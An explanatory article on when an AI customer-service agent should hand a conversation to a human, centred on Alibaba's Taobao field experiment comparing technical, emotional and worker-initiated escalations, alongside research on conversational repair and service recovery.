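# When an AI agent should hand a conversation to a human so that repair is still possible

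## What is a handoff, and what can a human still repair after one?

A handoff is the transfer of a live conversation, and responsibility for it, from an AI agent to a person. An AI agent here is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that talks with people turn by turn and can act for them, such as by looking up an order or issuing a refund. Companies and health services use these agents for customer service, technical support and health questions. The agents do not handle every conversation well, so operators keep people available to take over some conversations.

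A human who takes over from an AI agent still has the original problem to solve, and the customer or patient may already have explained it twice, received a wrong answer, or become frustrated. How much of this the human can repair may depend on what went wrong and when the handoff happened.

A breakdown is a point where the conversation stops serving the person. Escalation is the decision or signal that triggers a handoff. Repair means restoring what the breakdown damaged, which may be the solution to the problem, the shared understanding of it, or the person's willingness to go on. Recoverability is the chance that a competent human who takes over at a given moment can still reach a good outcome.

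### The steps of a handoff

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how customer service worked at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Every chat that the AI handled had a designated human worker, who supervised it and remained responsible for finishing it.

A handoff begins with a signal, followed by a decision and a wait. At Taobao, two algorithms monitored each AI chat. One scored the customer's wording for frustration, and the other tracked whether the request had drifted from the standard issues the AI could handle. When either algorithm detected a raised risk, the system passed control to the worker, who could also step in without an alert. The customer might then have to wait, because workers had about three chats open at once on average, and even a worker already assigned to the chat might be busy in another.

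The fourth step is the transfer of context, which is whatever the newcomer learns about the conversation so far. Taobao's supervisors could follow the AI's chats through a dedicated interface. In a worse arrangement, the newcomer sees nothing and the customer has to start over. In a warm transfer, the first party stays until the second has taken over, instead of only giving out a number or a link.

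After the human takes over and finishes the conversation, the operator measures the outcome. Alibaba used the customer's rating on a five-point scale and the retrial rate, the share of customers who made contact again about the same issue within seven days. Another common measure is the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human. It doesn't measure whether the problem was solved, so it also rises when customers give up before reaching a human.

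Escalation can start in four ways. The person may ask for a human, if they know one is available. An algorithm may raise an alert. A supervisor may step in on a hunch, but only in a chat they happen to be looking at. Or a fixed rule may apply, such as handing over after two failed answers. Taobao's older system came close to using a fixed rule. A rule-based chatbot sorted the inquiries, and any it failed to resolve went to a worker.

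### Four kinds of breakdown

The simplest breakdown occurs when the customer wants something that the AI has no means or authority to do. A human who has both can usually do it. Wang and colleagues call a handoff for this reason a technical escalation.

In a misunderstanding, the AI could have helped but answered a different question than the person asked. A third kind of problem is the loss of goodwill, where the person is frustrated or no longer trusts whoever is on the other end. When an algorithm detects signs of this and triggers a handoff, the handoff is called an emotional escalation. Human workers at Taobao largely preserved service quality after technical escalations but did much worse after emotional ones.

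The fourth kind is a danger that nobody in the conversation has noticed. Someone asking about a repeat prescription mentions chest pain in passing, and the agent answers only the question about the prescription. Clinicians use the term under-triage for judging a case less urgent than it is. Such a conversation can be quick and polite to the end, so the person's tone and a satisfaction score may not reveal the problem.

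Taobao's two monitors match the first and third kinds fairly well. They match misunderstanding less well, because a request that the AI misread from the start may not drift, and the customer may stay calm for several rounds while getting useless answers.

### The refund chat

The appendix to the Taobao study gives an example of this kind of misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues use it to explain how they labeled transcripts, so it isn't evidence of how a typical handoff goes. The example is nine rounds long, where a round is one exchange of messages.

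The customer says hello, and the AI guesses that the question is about a closed transaction. The customer says no and asks why the refund was only 598 when the payment was 653. The AI apologizes but asks nothing. The customer sends a screenshot of the refund bill. In round 3, the AI replies from a standard script that the refund has gone through and there is no issue with it.

The AI missed the difference of 55 between the two amounts, both of which the customer had given a round earlier. The customer had asked about the size of the refund, but the AI replied about whether it had been processed.

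The human worker took over at round 4. The customer was protesting that the package was still unopened, and a round later asked where the money was. The worker asked for a moment to check, had the customer confirm the order number, and in round 6 explained that the purchase had included a service fee, which the customer had left out of the refund request. The worker offered to refund the rest, and by round 7 the customer had received it. The remaining messages are thanks and good wishes.

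In the study, the worker scored three out of three for the solution and two out of three for empathy, the mark for general or templated sympathy. The missing fee seems to have mattered more than any special warmth. The researchers scored the customer's negative sentiment in each round from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe), and it never rose above 2, so the worker took over a customer who was puzzled but hardly angry.

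### Repair of misunderstanding in talk

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, describe repair in a way that helps explain why round 4 was still a good moment. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks preferred the word "repair" to "correction" in their 1977 paper, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, because people often rework talk that contains no error, as when they search for a name, and leave obvious errors uncorrected. They also distinguished starting a repair from completing it, since some attempts fail.

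Nearly all the repairs they studied began within three turns, counting the turn that contained the problem. Speakers may fix their own words in that turn or just after it. The listener may ask about them in the next turn, with "Huh?" or "You mean...?", or the speaker may return to the problem in the turn after that. Listeners tend to wait until the speaker has had a chance to make the repair, and even when they point out a problem, they mostly leave the speaker to fix it.

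Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, explained how the last chances to repair a misunderstanding arise. When B replies to A, the reply shows how B understood A. If B got it wrong, A can notice and say "No, I mean...", which Schegloff calls third position repair. If A doesn't notice and carries on, A's next remark may show B the mistake, and B can then make a fourth position repair. In one recorded call, a civil defense director phones a man called Phil to ask about trucks. The man's son, also called Phil, answers and goes along with the greeting until the director asks about trucks, when he says, "Oh you want my daddy."

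After that the chance passes, because a misunderstanding shows only when somebody responds to the misunderstood remark. Once the conversation moves on, the error stays hidden unless the subject comes up again, so the limit is not a strict count of turns. In a call to a radio show, a teenager repaired a misunderstanding about "robbing" more than a page of transcript later, when the host referred back to it. Ekberg, in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, describes a rare case in which the trouble came up after all the usual positions for repair had passed. The speaker explained, but this did not lead to a revised answer to the original remark.

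In another of Schegloff's radio calls, a misunderstanding turned into a loss of goodwill because nobody repaired it in time. During the Vietnam War, a host and a caller were comparing Vietnam with Korea and lost track of which country each meant by "there". The caller said that American troops were there under the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam and called it a "cockeyed idea". Each was ready to believe that the other was ignorant or rude, and by the end they were nearly shouting. The caller later rang back with a page reference from the World Almanac, the host discovered the mix-up and apologized, and they parted on good terms. Schegloff points out that the second call came about because of the radio format, and that otherwise the two might never have spoken again.

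For Schegloff, the people talking judge whether a repair has succeeded. The misunderstood speaker usually shows that it has by accepting the new reply as fitting. The refund chat passes that test. The AI's third reply was the first to show plainly that it had misread the complaint. The customer protested in the next message, and the worker's first message answered that protest.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI handoffs. First, Schegloff limited the account to ordinary conversation, in which the person who misunderstood is still there to reconsider. A handoff removes the AI that misunderstood, and the human who takes over can spot the misreading only by seeing the earlier turns or having the customer repeat the story. Second, third position repair requires the speaker to notice the misunderstanding. A customer who reads that there is no issue with the refund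 could easily conclude that the company is refusing to pay, rather than that the AI misunderstood.

### Recovery after a service failure

In research on customer service, a service failure is a performance that falls below what the customer expected, and recovery is the organization's response. *Linkages between service recovery system and customer justice perceptions* says that recovery aims to return customers to their state before the failure. Sometimes customers end up more satisfied than they were before the failure, which *Recover From Failure* discusses as the "service recovery paradox".

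When a service fails and the attempt to recover from it also fails, researchers call it a double deviation. The term dates to 1990, when Bitner, Booms and Tetreault published *The Service Encounter*. They collected 700 incidents from customers of airlines, hotels and restaurants to find out which events and employee behaviors distinguish very good encounters from very bad ones.

The refund chat was arguably a double deviation before any human joined it. The customer saw the short refund as a failure, and the AI's assurance that all was well was a failed attempt to deal with it. An agent that handles complaints will often be in this position, because the people who reach it have already been let down once.

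After a double deviation, the company mainly needs to restore trust. Pacheco, Pizzutti and colleagues (2018), in *Trust recovery tactics after double deviation*, tested the timing of two remedies in experiments with students, employees of a financial institution and online workers. An apology worked best immediately or within two days of the second failure. A promise that the failure would not happen again worked best later, after 15 days in one experiment and 30 in the other. Their explanation is that customers see a prompt apology as a sign of integrity, while a promise is a sign of competence and is more convincing once the company has had time to find the cause. They also report earlier work by Basso and Pizzutti in which financial compensation restored trust no better than doing nothing.

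These delays lasted days or weeks, while the average Taobao chat lasted under eight minutes, so we can't use the results to decide when an agent should hand off a chat. But they suggest that repaying the missing money and regaining the customer's trust are separate tasks.

### Rupture and repair in psychotherapy

The psychologists Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran describe a rupture in therapy as a strain or breakdown in the collaboration between patient and therapist. Some patients confront the therapist with a complaint, while others withdraw by going quiet, changing the subject or agreeing too readily. The therapist repairs the rupture by discussing it openly with the patient, including the therapist's own part in it. The repair succeeds if the two can work together again, and the patient may also learn that a relationship can survive a conflict.

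The idea of withdrawal is useful outside therapy, because a person who has given up on a conversation may become brief and polite, and an algorithm that scores wording for frustration could miss this. The method of repair is harder to apply to a handoff, because it relies on the therapist who was there when the strain arose, and a handoff brings in someone new. A human worker can apologize for what the AI did, but has to build a new working relationship with the customer.

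### Three meanings of "late"

People who say that a handoff came too late may mean one of three things. The first is lateness in clock time, measured in minutes for a chat or days for a complaint. Pacheco and colleagues used "late" in this sense and found that a promise was better when it came later.

A handoff may also be late in turns, which is closer to what matters in Schegloff's account. Turns can be counted from the start, or lateness can be measured as progress through the finished conversation. Wang and colleagues do the second when they plot escalations on a scale from the beginning of a chat to its end. Lateness on this scale depends partly on what the human does after taking over. If the first round is 0 percent and the last is 100, the takeover in the refund chat came at 37.5 percent. If the worker had solved the problem at once and the chat had ended at round 5, the same takeover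 would have come at 75 percent.

The third meaning concerns the person's state. Someone who arrives furious after a week of unanswered emails is in a late state at the first message, while another customer may stay calm for twenty rounds. The refund customer was still only mildly annoyed after three fruitless rounds.

Which of these matters most probably depends on the breakdown. A human with the right permissions can make up for a missing ability at almost any point, as long as the customer is still there. Misunderstandings get harder to find as the conversation goes on, and goodwill depends on the person's state. Time matters most when a danger has gone unnoticed, because the person with chest pain may already be short of time two turns into a friendly chat.

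## What did the Alibaba field experiment find when humans took over from an AI?

For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba gave its AI agent to some of Taobao's customer service workers but not to others. Humans took over about two thirds of the chats the AI started. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare several thousand handoffs with similar chats that a human had handled from the beginning.

### Design of the experiment

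Alibaba randomly assigned 647 remote gig workers by employee ID, 302 to the treatment group and 345 to the control group. They had been in the job for about a year on average. The treated workers supervised the AI in simple chats and handled the rest themselves, while the control workers handled all their chats without the AI.

Taobao classified a chat as AI-eligible if it concerned a standard issue that the AI could resolve on its own. All other chats went to a human. The data covered 680,676 chats, of which only 39,432 (5.8 percent) were AI-eligible. Alibaba labeled the control group's chats the same way, so the data also included AI-eligible chats that humans had handled alone.

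Neither group had the AI during the first two weeks of August, and those weeks served as a baseline. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two groups and anything that affected all workers at once, such as a sales promotion. The researchers also adjusted for each worker's workload and mix of customers on the previous day. They found no sign that the AI changed how many chats workers had open at once, and the mix of issues stayed much the same.

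Of the five authors, Jia works for Alibaba and Zhu has held a full-time research post on site there since July 2022. Those ties probably gave the team access to such detailed records. The results don't make Alibaba's AI look especially good.

### The AI and its two monitors

Alibaba developed the agent in May 2024 around a large language model. The agent inferred the customer's issue from the order and chat history, asked clarifying questions, and then proposed a solution by following Taobao's standard operating procedures, which are decision trees with set responses and actions. Human workers also followed standard procedures.

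Alibaba saw two ways a chat with the AI could go wrong. The customer might become frustrated by the AI's failed attempts and begin to doubt who or what was answering, or might change the request mid-chat to something the AI couldn't handle. Alibaba built a monitor for each problem.

The emotional escalations came from alerts by the sentiment monitor, which checked the customer's wording, and the technical ones came from alerts by the intention monitor, which tracked the customer's request.

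The paper's appendix describes the monitors but gives no thresholds or error rates. So we don't know how many frustrated customers the sentiment monitor missed, or how long customers had typically been frustrated before it raised an alert.

Human-initiated escalations were those in which a worker took over before any alert. Alibaba's records don't divide these escalations into technical and emotional cases, but Wang and colleagues read the chats and concluded that there were both.

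### Overall effects

The AI made AI-eligible chats about 15 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on the five-point scale. The retrial rate rose by 2.3 percentage points in the daily analysis, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.5 points in the hourly analysis, which was. So the AI may have left slightly more problems unsolved, but the evidence is weak.

The treated workers' other chats, which did not involve the AI, became 1.8 percent shorter and were rated 0.091 points higher. The workers switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the AI had reduced their workload.

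In an earlier experiment on Taobao, by contrast, only the workers could see the AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. The trial ran for four weeks in January and February 2024 with 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points and did not change retrials within three days. Workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimated that using them raised ratings by 0.184 points.

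When workers used a suggestion, they mostly sent it unedited, so customers don't seem to mind AI-written text itself, at least when a person is running the conversation. But the two experiments covered different kinds of chats, and the assistant mostly helped at the beginning, so we can't tell from them exactly how much harm putting the AI in charge did.

### How the researchers matched the chats

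The overall figures combine chats that the AI finished alone with chats that a human took over. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues sorted the treated workers' AI-eligible chats by type of escalation. For each chat, they then looked for a comparable one that a control worker had handled from start to finish.

The matching used twelve variables. Three were the chat's issue category and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message, which a language model scored. Three more were the customer's VIP status, years on the platform and number of earlier chats. The other six described the worker's experience and past performance, including ratings and workload.

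A statistical model combined these variables into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a chat with those characteristics was in the treated group. The researchers then paired each treated chat with the control chat whose score was closest. They used each control chat only once within a type and limited how far apart a pair could be. They found partners for 11,069 of the 11,507 treated chats, and the paired chats were similar on nearly every measure.

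Matching makes each type of escalation comparable with its own control chats, but not with the other types. Payment questions, for example, made up 73 percent of the chats that the AI finished alone and 41 percent of the technical escalations. Alibaba also didn't randomize how a chat failed or when the worker took over, so differences between the types may not be due to timing.

### Results by type of escalation

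The table gives the difference between each type of AI chat and its matched chats, which a human handled throughout.

| Type of chat | AI chats | Duration | Retrial rate | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human-initiated escalation | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (significant only at the 10% level) | −0.524 |
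| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

The changes in duration given here differ from those in the paper. Wang and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is a good approximation only for small coefficients. The exact change for a coefficient b is e^b − 1. For emotional escalations, the coefficient of 0.408 means a rise of 50 percent, while the paper reports 40.8 percent. For chats without an escalation, the coefficient of −0.646 means a fall of 48 percent, while the paper reports 64.6 percent.

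In technical escalations, where the problem was beyond the AI's abilities, the AI's failed attempt did little lasting harm. Customers spent about a fifth longer in the chat, counting the time with the AI, but they came back no more often and gave about the same rating. The margin of error is small enough to rule out an average drop of more than about 0.2 rating points.

Emotional escalations were much worse on all three measures. With a 50 percent increase, a chat that would have taken eight minutes with a human takes twelve, and the customer was still more likely to come back with the same problem afterward.

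The results for human-initiated escalations fall in between. Retrials went down, although chance alone would produce a difference that large almost one time in ten. Ratings fell less than after emotional escalations, but few customers leave ratings, and each estimate is based on fewer than 450 of them. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about −1.27 to −0.58 for emotional escalations and from −0.89 to −0.16 for human-initiated ones. Because these intervals overlap, the ratings are not firm evidence that customers were happier when a worker stepped in unprompted. The difference between the two types is clearer in the retrial rates.

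The last row of the table covers chats in which neither monitor raised an alert and no worker saw a reason to step in. The AI finished these in about half the time, and customers came back no more often than after a human chat. Yet they rated these chats almost as low as those with an emotional escalation. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's style of communication, since there was no sign in the retrial rate that it solved fewer problems. Some customers may also have given up without coming back, which the retrial rate wouldn't show.

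The average of the four rating changes, weighted by number of chats, is about −0.45, close to the overall estimate of −0.412. About two thirds of that drop comes from chats that no human entered. Better handoffs could prevent only part of the rest, unless they also reached some of the dissatisfied customers who never triggered an alert.

### Why emotional escalations went badly, according to the researchers

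Wang and colleagues argue that the alert came too late, when the customer was already so frustrated that the worker saw little chance of success and put in less effort.

Customers' first messages support the first part of this account. On the study's five-point scale, these messages had an average negative sentiment of 1.73 in chats that ended in an emotional escalation and 1.84 in chats that ended in a technical one. The customers who later set off the sentiment monitor were therefore not unusually angry when they arrived, which suggests that much of their frustration built up while they talked to the AI. However, the score can miss some irritation, because a first message may be only "Hello".

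The researchers then plotted the timing of escalations and customers' negative sentiment over the course of a chat. Emotional escalations were concentrated in the later stages, while technical and human-initiated ones came much earlier. Negative sentiment had already risen substantially by the time of the typical emotional escalation, but was still moderate when the other two types occurred.

The human's part of the chat affects this measure of lateness, so it helps to count rounds from the start as well. Emotional escalations were late by this count too. Rough estimates from the paper's averages suggest that the AI had conducted about seven rounds before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one and between three and four before a human-initiated one.

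The researchers measured effort using only what workers did after taking over. They used a language model to score the workers' messages on three-point scales for empathy, information seeking and solution quality, and to label whether the worker had been proactive, for example by volunteering an explanation. Two research assistants independently scored samples of 500 chats, and their agreed scores matched the model's in 92 to 95 percent of cases on these four measures.

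| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Human-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply delay | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Rounds handled by the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Information seeking (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Solution provision (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
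| Chats with a proactive worker | 58% | 44% | 57% |

After an emotional escalation, workers wrote about one message fewer than in the other chats, asked for less information, offered weaker solutions and were less often proactive, though they were just as empathetic. Getting less help with the problem could explain why more of the frustrated customers had to come back.

Workers made about as much effort when they stepped in on their own as when the intention monitor triggered the takeover. Both kinds of takeover usually came early, so Wang and colleagues conclude that timing affects effort more than who starts the escalation. In their view, a worker who takes over while the customer is only mildly annoyed still thinks the chat is worth saving.

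Some of the effort figures are stronger evidence than others. The difference in proactivity is large, and the difference in the number of messages is clear. The worker's share of all rounds is a weak measure of effort, because it falls automatically when the AI has talked for longer before the takeover. Replies were only a second slower than after technical escalations, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers had also told the language model to give low scores when a chat contained little evidence, so workers who wrote less may have scored lower partly for that reason.

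Workers can reply slowly for reasons other than giving up. *Cognitive and emotional load influence response time of service agents*, a study of 145,995 service chats by Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov, found that agents took longer to respond when customers expressed more emotion. Wang and colleagues considered whether their workers were thinking more carefully, but thought disengagement more likely because the workers didn't write more when they replied more slowly.

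### Learned helplessness

Wang and colleagues link the drop in effort to learned helplessness, an idea from experiments on animals. *From helplessness to controllability* traces the idea to an accidental discovery by two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave dogs 64 trials in which a tone accompanied a shock to the feet. When they later put the dogs in a box where jumping over a small hurdle would end the shock, most failed to learn to jump, although dogs without the earlier training learned easily.

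People can reach a similar state. According to *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, people who learn that outcomes don't depend on their actions may feel that effort is pointless, even when it would help. On Taobao, this would mean that workers had failed to win over angry customers so often that they stopped trying, even with some they could have helped.

Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a co-author of the study, said in the Tuck School of Business article *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that the results were poor because a customer's negative feelings are very hard to turn around and because workers know this and put in less effort. If the first reason is the main one, the workers may have judged the situation correctly and saved their energy for other chats, which isn't helplessness in the original sense.

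The study can't settle this, because the researchers measured what the workers wrote, not what they believed. The treated workers also had only about three emotional escalations each during the experiment. That seems too few to teach anyone helplessness, although they could have learned it earlier from other angry customers.

Pay may also have affected workers' effort. Workers earned a fee for each chat, and a quality bonus multiplied that fee in AI-ineligible chats. Wang and colleagues describe the pay for AI-eligible chats as based on volume and mention no such bonus. If there was none, a worker with three chats open would have had a financial reason to put the most effort into the AI-ineligible ones. The same pay rule covered every type of escalation, so it can't by itself explain why workers did less for frustrated customers, but it may have made difficult chats easier to neglect.

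### An AI from 2024

Alibaba's agent was about three months old at the time of the experiment and is now more than two years old. The company gave it only a small share of its chats then, and it finished about a third of those without a human. Newer models are much more capable, so fewer customers probably reach the limits of what the AI can do, which would change the proportions of the different types of escalation.

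AI agents still fail often enough to need people. Zhang (2026) reported in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* that the strongest model tested by Alibaba.com, Alibaba Group's wholesale site, completed 61.7 percent of its tasks. We can't compare that figure directly with the Taobao results because the tasks were different.

The findings about the workers may hold up longer than those about the AI. A better agent would frustrate fewer customers, and a better monitor might detect frustration sooner. But a worker who takes over after seven useless rounds with a newer model will still face an angry customer, and there is no obvious reason why that customer would be easier to win back.

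## Is it the delay that does the damage, or the kind of failure?

On Taobao, the handoffs that went worst differed from the others in two ways: workers took over later, and the customers were frustrated. Wang and colleagues stress the delay, while their co-author Lu, speaking to the Tuck School of Business, stressed the frustration.

If delay does the damage, a company should hand chats over sooner. But if the damage depends on the kind of failure, an earlier handoff would give the worker the same problem a few minutes sooner, and the company would gain more by preventing that kind of failure.

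### What Alibaba randomized

Alibaba randomized only which workers supervised the AI. That makes the overall drop in ratings hard to dispute, but comparing types of escalation can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of their other differences.

Emotional and technical escalations involved different mixes of issues, which could push the results either way. Payment questions made up 58 percent of the emotional escalations and 41 percent of the technical ones. Wang and colleagues compared each type with its own control chats, which had a similar mix of issues. That helps, but the AI may do more harm on some issues than on others, in which case the types would differ even if every worker had taken over at the same moment. The researchers call their evidence on timing descriptive.

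### Chats that turned sour

The matching creates a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues paired chats using only what they knew at the start, such as the customer's first message and the worker's record. But an emotional escalation is a chat in which the customer became frustrated or suspicious later on. Its match in the control group began the same way but may have gone well.

Some customers get angry no matter who answers, perhaps because the rules don't allow the refund they want. The sentiment monitor put many of these customers into one category in the treatment group, while in the control group they stayed mixed in with everyone else. The comparison therefore makes emotional escalations look more damaging than they were.

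A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The sentiment monitor picked out 972 of the 11,507 treated chats, or 8.4 percent. Suppose that neither the AI nor the timing did any harm, that the monitor's score followed a bell curve, and that outcomes got worse in proportion to the score. The flagged chats would still do worse than the average chat, by

gap = r × SD × 1.83

Here r is the correlation between the monitor's score and the outcome, and SD is the outcome's standard deviation. The 1.83 is how many standard deviations the average of the top 8.4 percent of a bell curve is above the overall average.

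Ratings on Taobao had a standard deviation of 1.77, so a correlation of 0.29 would produce the entire gap of 0.928 points. For retrials, where the standard deviation was 0.50, a correlation of only 0.07 would produce the whole 6-point rise. A monitor designed to find unhappy customers could easily reach those correlations. Selection could therefore explain a lot of the result, though not necessarily all of it.

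Wang and colleagues can reply that customers in emotional escalations began the chat no angrier than their partners in the control group. So these customers were not visibly furious from the first message, but they may still have had problems that were bound to upset them.

The researchers also have the transcripts of the control chats. They used a language model to score customers' sentiment round by round in 11,507 chats, exactly the number in the treatment group. If they scored the control chats too, or ran Alibaba's sentiment monitor on them, they could find the customers who became frustrated with a human and compare them with the frustrated customers in the treatment group.

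Selection works in the opposite direction for chats without an escalation. Nothing in them alarmed a monitor or a worker, so they were probably easier than average. Customers still rated them far below similar human chats, and the AI's true effect may have been even worse than this gap.

Human-initiated escalations could be biased in either direction. Workers may have stepped into the hardest chats, as the researchers feared, or into the ones they knew how to fix. If they chose the chats they could fix, that would help explain why those customers came back less often.

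Ratings are also weak evidence because most customers don't leave one. In the matched sample for emotional escalations, customers rated 23 percent of chats, compared with 15 to 17 percent for the other types. If the control customers in that sample left ratings at the usual rate of 17 percent, about 30 percent of the customers with an emotional escalation did. Angry customers may be more likely to leave a rating, which would exaggerate the drop. Wang and colleagues checked that the share of customers leaving ratings was similar for treated and control workers overall, but they don't report that check for each type of escalation. The retrial rate avoids this problem because it covers every customer.

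### Contact with the AI, workers' effort and pay

Customers also gave low ratings to chats that the AI finished alone, so much of the 0.928-point drop after emotional escalations may come from talking to the AI at all rather than from the late takeover. The drops for the two kinds of chat differ by only 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.39 either way, so the ratings provide no evidence that a late takeover did more harm than no takeover.

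The retrial rates do differ between the two, by 6.6 points with a margin of error of about 4.5. Wang and colleagues could also point to the technical escalations, where customers talked to the same AI and gave normal ratings. Either a few rounds with the AI do no lasting harm, or a human who solves the problem makes up for them.

The evidence on workers' effort probably makes them look more discouraged than they were. The clearest example is their share of all rounds, which was 43 percent. It would have been only about 45 percent even if workers had handled as many rounds after an emotional escalation as after a technical one.

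The number of messages is a better measure, but it differed only slightly. Workers sent 1.73 per round after emotional escalations and 1.83 after technical ones. Some of the shortfall may come from customers leaving before workers could send more.

The content of the messages gives Wang and colleagues a better answer, since workers were clearly less proactive and offered weaker solutions. But the customer's behavior may have affected both measures. The researchers could check this by comparing chats in which the customer stayed to the end, or by comparing how the same worker behaved in both types of chat.

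Alibaba paid for AI-eligible chats by volume whether the AI or a human handled them, so the apparent lack of a quality bonus is less of a problem for the comparison with the control group. It is more of a problem for applying the result to other companies, because a company that rewards good service might see a smaller drop in effort.

Alibaba's records could test this too. The quality bonus did apply to the 641,244 AI-ineligible chats, and some of those customers must have been angry. If workers made a full effort with the angry ones, pay would be a likely reason for the weaker effort elsewhere. If workers made less effort with them too, the researchers' account of discouraged workers would look stronger.

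### Experiments on when and how people reach a human

In *Chatbots and service failure*, Huang and Dootson (2022) studied how 145 participants reacted when a chatbot failed and a human employee was available. They varied whether participants learned about the employee early or late in the conversation.

People who found out late that a human was available were more likely to respond with emotion-focused coping, which means dealing with the feelings a problem causes instead of the problem itself, and here that led to aggression. This supports the idea that delay does harm, although the delay was in telling people about the human. A company could disclose early and still hand off late, because someone who knows from the start that a person is available may put up with several more rounds of the chatbot.

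The effect reversed for people who felt they were participating heavily in the service, who were more likely to become aggressive when they heard early that a human was available. According to QUT, the Australian university where Dootson works, such customers may value a relationship with the company. An early offer could suggest to them that the company had staff available but didn't think they deserved a human from the start.

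That explanation came after an unexpected result, and dividing 145 people by both timing and participation leaves few in each group, so I would be wary of designing a service around it. Still, the study doesn't support a simple rule that earlier is better. QUT's advice to companies to mention the human early fits only some of the customers in the study.

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) examines the wait that follows a chatbot's failure. In an initial survey, 400 people recalled a recent contact with customer service. Chatbots had resolved the problem in 34 to 42 percent of cases and live agents in 79 to 87 percent. Most chatbot users had waited less than a minute, while most live-agent users had waited longer.

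The researchers then ran online experiments that reproduced this choice. Participants could wait in line for a live agent who always succeeded, or go straight to a chatbot that might fail. If the chatbot failed, they had to wait in line for a live agent after all. The expected time with the chatbot was

expected time = s + (1 − p)(w + h)

where s is the time with the chatbot, p is its chance of success, w is the wait after a failure and h is the time with the live agent. With 20 seconds for each stage and a chatbot that succeeded half the time, this came to 40 seconds, the same as 20 seconds in line and 20 with a live agent. In the shorter version of the experiment, Kagan and colleagues varied w from 0 to 40 seconds, which moved the expected total from 30 to 50 seconds.

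Each participant made 33 such choices and then sat through three of them in real time before being paid. In the first experiment, 597 people passed all the checks. Fewer of them chose the chatbot when the wait after a failure was longer, so Kagan and colleagues recommend giving people faster access to a live agent after a chatbot fails.

Participants also avoided the chatbot more often than the expected times could justify, partly because they disliked being transferred. This dislike remained even when the researchers removed the labels and made both options completely predictable, so that people knew they would go through two stages. A handoff may therefore do some damage in itself, whenever it happens.

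The chatbot label alone made no difference in a preliminary test. A hundred people chose between two services that differed only in whether a human or a chatbot handled the first stage, and each failed half the time. Forty-nine chose the human and 51 the chatbot. But in the main experiment, the label put people off when the waits were longer. The effect was slightly stronger in a later experiment, in which research assistants played the live agents in a real chat.

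Another of the experiments changed how the chatbot failed. In one version it admitted when it had no solution, and in the other it always offered one, right or wrong. With the same odds and waiting times, people were more willing to use the chatbot that admitted failure, but only when the waits were short. This suggests that the kind of failure can matter even when the delay is the same.

Participants in these experiments really waited, but none had a real service problem, such as a lost parcel or a refused refund. Kagan and colleagues measured which service people chose, not how well a human could calm them down afterward. The results show that people dislike waiting after a failure, but not that the wait makes the failure harder to repair.

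### Experiments on false information

In *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's accuracy while keeping the service the same. A hallucination is a false or unsupported answer that an AI presents as fact, such as the wrong screen size for a phone. The chatbot gave prewritten answers, so the researchers could control how much false information each participant received.

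They ran two experiments based on imagined shopping scenarios, with 236 and 364 participants. Each experiment had four groups, which varied by whether the level of false information was high or low and whether a human agent tried to put things right. In the second experiment, they also measured technical frustration, which was annoyance that the chatbot was getting in the way, and cognitive dissonance, which was the discomfort of having trusted a source that turned out to be wrong.

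The human agent weakened the link between false information and frustration, but did not significantly affect the link between false information and dissonance. So a human may relieve the annoyance of a failed chat without removing the feeling of having been misled. If that is right, a company can't make up for every kind of failure by sending in a human quickly.

This result has limitations. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the false information and the human agent but only measured the two reactions, so the links between those reactions and people's judgments are correlations. The lack of a statistically significant result also doesn't prove that the human had no effect. Finally, participants rated the chatbot's service, and they could reasonably have been grateful to the human who corrected the chatbot while still thinking badly of it.

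The conference paper *AI Chatbots* distinguishes process failures, such as an inappropriate reply, from outcome failures, such as a payment that doesn't go through. After a process failure, customers were more aggressive toward a humanlike chatbot than toward a less humanlike one. After an outcome failure, they were highly aggressive toward both. Making a chatbot more or less humanlike may therefore change how customers react to an inappropriate reply, but it won't help much if their payment has failed.

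### Evidence from real customers

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas at a meal subscription company, where customers often dealt with a chatbot before reaching a human. The experiment covered 138 human agents and more than 250,000 chats. The company gave the agents access to AI-suggested replies at different times, and the researchers compared chats with and without this help. They measured the sentiment of each customer's first and last messages on a scale with a maximum of 2.

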